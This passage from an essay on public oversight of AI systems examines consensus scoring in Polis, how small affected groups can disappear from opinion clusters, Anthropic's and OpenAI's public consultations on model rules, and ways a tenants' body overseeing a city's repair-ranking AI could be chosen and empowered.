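Multiplying the groups' agreement rates protects minorities that the software recognises as groups, but organised voters can exploit it. If a hundred campaigners vote identically on every statement, the software might place them in a group of their own, and they could then give almost any statement a low score by rejecting it together. The score also tends to fall as the number of groups rises. Agreement of 80% in every group gives 0.64 with two groups and 0.51 with three, so scores from different consultations aren't directly comparable.

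### How a harmed group can vanish

A small, unorganised group with a lot at stake may never appear on the map as a separate group. Suppose 1,000 tenants take part, 800 in one opinion group and 200 in the other. The 800 include 50 tenants with disabilities who agree with their neighbours about noise, rubbish, rents and almost everything else. One statement is that the AI system should rank faults by the number of households they affect, which would put a broken stairlift at the bottom because it affects only one.

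Only five of the 50 agree, but 720 of the other 750 in their group do, so the group's agreement rate is 725 out of 800, or 91%. If 85% of the second group agrees, the consensus score is 0.91 × 0.85, or 0.77. If the software had treated the 50 as a third group, the score would have been 0.96 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 0.08.

The software groups people by their votes on all the statements, and these 50 tenants differ on only one, so it is unlikely to separate them. The organisers would have to think of disability in advance, ask tenants about it or check the city's records, and report disabled tenants' votes separately.

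### What Anthropic's participants changed

In 2023, Anthropic used Polis to let members of the public write rules for a chatbot, inviting them to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The results went into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model learns to follow during training.

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region. The company's tools didn't let the researchers balance the sample by race. The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter is understandable, but AI systems also affect the people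 it excluded.

Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as a rule that the AI should report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. Starting with the highest consensus scores, they selected statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that training would work as usual. The lowest score among the selected statements was 0.723.

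Polis found only two opinion groups. If both agreed equally with a statement, it needed about 85% support in each to reach 0.723. That is a demanding standard, but up to 15% of each group could still have rejected the statement. The data couldn't have shown much about small minorities anyway, because each of the 275 statements received only about 140 votes on average. A community making up 5% of participants would have cast around seven votes on each.

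About half of the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions.

The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. The two models did about equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and raters found them about equally helpful. On opinion-survey questions, the answers from the public's model were two to three percentage points less representative of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this was because it declined to give an opinion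 more often. They had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution.

### What OpenAI's participants changed

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a consultation on the Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave. The consultation differed from Anthropic's process, first in its task.

| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 1,002 adults in the United States | About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States |
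| Requirement | Some familiarity with generative AI | Able to read English |
| Task | Vote on rules and propose new ones | Rank four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts |
| Who wrote the material | Mostly participants, after 21 statements from the researchers | OpenAI |
| Who chose the changes | Researchers, using the consensus score | OpenAI's internal reviewers |

OpenAI asked participants to rank answers without requiring them to read the Model Spec. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the document, and the company looked for places where the two sets of rankings differed. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time on average. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

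Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposals, which then went through internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content on any topic for a broad audience. The new wording appears in the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), so a user can ask for a speech supporting a candidate. LLMBase also reports that participants gave substantial support to allowing both political content tailored to particular people and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI kept its ban on the tailored political content because of the risk of mass targeting and put off allowing erotica until it had done more research.

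There is a good argument for overruling the participants about political targeting. They ranked the answers to one prompt at a time, and one letter written to persuade one neighbour looks harmless, though a million such letters might not. But participants had no chance to consider that argument and change their minds, and OpenAI didn't show them its final proposals. OpenAI also has a stake in what its models may write, so in its internal review it is judging its own cause.

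In the undated *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment. Neither company seems to have published a successor with new participants in 2026.

Both companies consulted a broad public, not specifically the people with the most at stake. A perfectly representative sample of 1,000 people would include about ten from a community that makes up 1% of the population.

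### Open doors, lotteries and reserved seats

The tenants' body has to choose its members somehow, and an organised group could capture it, gaining far more influence than its numbers justify. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 tenants are campaigning to have their own block repaired first, while 200 others live in flats with severe damp.

If the city holds an open meeting, 90 of the campaigners might come, along with 5% of everyone else. The campaigners are 1% of tenants but would then cast 15% of the votes. An open meeting does attract people who care, and politically motivated users flagged false posts quite accurately on Birdwatch. But the meeting is less likely to attract a parent who works evenings and has a child with asthma in a damp flat. Online voting makes it easier to take part, but it also lets campaigners vote more than once unless the city checks identities.

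A lottery keeps campaigners from taking most of the seats. If the city draws 50 members at random from all tenants, it can expect an average of 0.5 campaigners and one tenant from the damp flats. There is still a 36% chance that no tenant from the damp flats is drawn, and this rises to 60% if those tenants are half as likely as others to accept an invitation. Paying members and providing childcare would probably do more to include them than drawing extra names.

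Reserved seats guarantee that someone from the damp flats is there. The city could set aside five of the 50 seats and fill them by a second lottery, using its inspection records to decide who is eligible. If it let a tenants' association pick the five instead, the campaigners would need to win over only the association. The city could still abuse its control of the records, for example by defining "severe damp" so narrowly that hardly anyone qualifies. Somebody else should therefore be able to challenge the list.

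Five of the 50 members can explain what damp does to a child's lungs, but they can lose every vote by 45 to 5. With 26 seats, they could win every vote, including ones in which they put a patch of mould ahead of another tenant's broken heating. As with the juries of different sizes considered earlier, the arithmetic doesn't determine which choice is fair. A workable mixture might have 45 members chosen by general lottery and five by the second lottery, with an open meeting where anyone can put an item on the agenda. No published trial seems to have compared these methods for overseeing an AI system.

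### Advice or power?

A vote is only one way for people to have a say. Fung and Gray also count a right to speak, or a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect people. The Anthropic and OpenAI consultations were advisory, since the companies decided what to do with the results.

Advice is easy to ignore. If the tenants make ten recommendations and the city adopts only the six that cost nothing, it can still say it followed most of their advice. Requiring the city to respond publicly to each recommendation would make this harder to hide, but the city could still refuse the other four. Tenants may also stop giving up their evenings once they see which recommendations the city adopts.

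When a body's decisions are binding, people have more reason to take part in it and more reason to try to capture it. Binding votes also bring back the objection that tenants would be judging their own case, but the city can limit this problem by choosing what the votes decide. If tenants could set the repair budget, they could all gain at the taxpayers' expense. If the council sets the budget and tenants decide only the order of repairs, moving one tenant up the list moves someone else down, which gives the other tenants a reason to object.

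Individual disputes need different treatment from general rules. A rule that puts damp before broken lifts affects thousands of people, many of whom don't know yet whether they will benefit from it, while a complaint that the system ranked Mrs Ahmed's kitchen too low affects only her and whoever is next in the queue. The tenants could set the rule and leave the complaint to people from another city, who would see the details of the fault but not the name or address.

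The city might also keep the power to suspend a rule in an emergency, provided it gives its reasons and the suspension expires after a month. However power is divided, the tenants can't tell whether the AI system is following their rule unless they can see how it ranked past requests. An advisory body can only ask for those records, so tenants may benefit more from a right to inspect them than from a binding vote on the rule.
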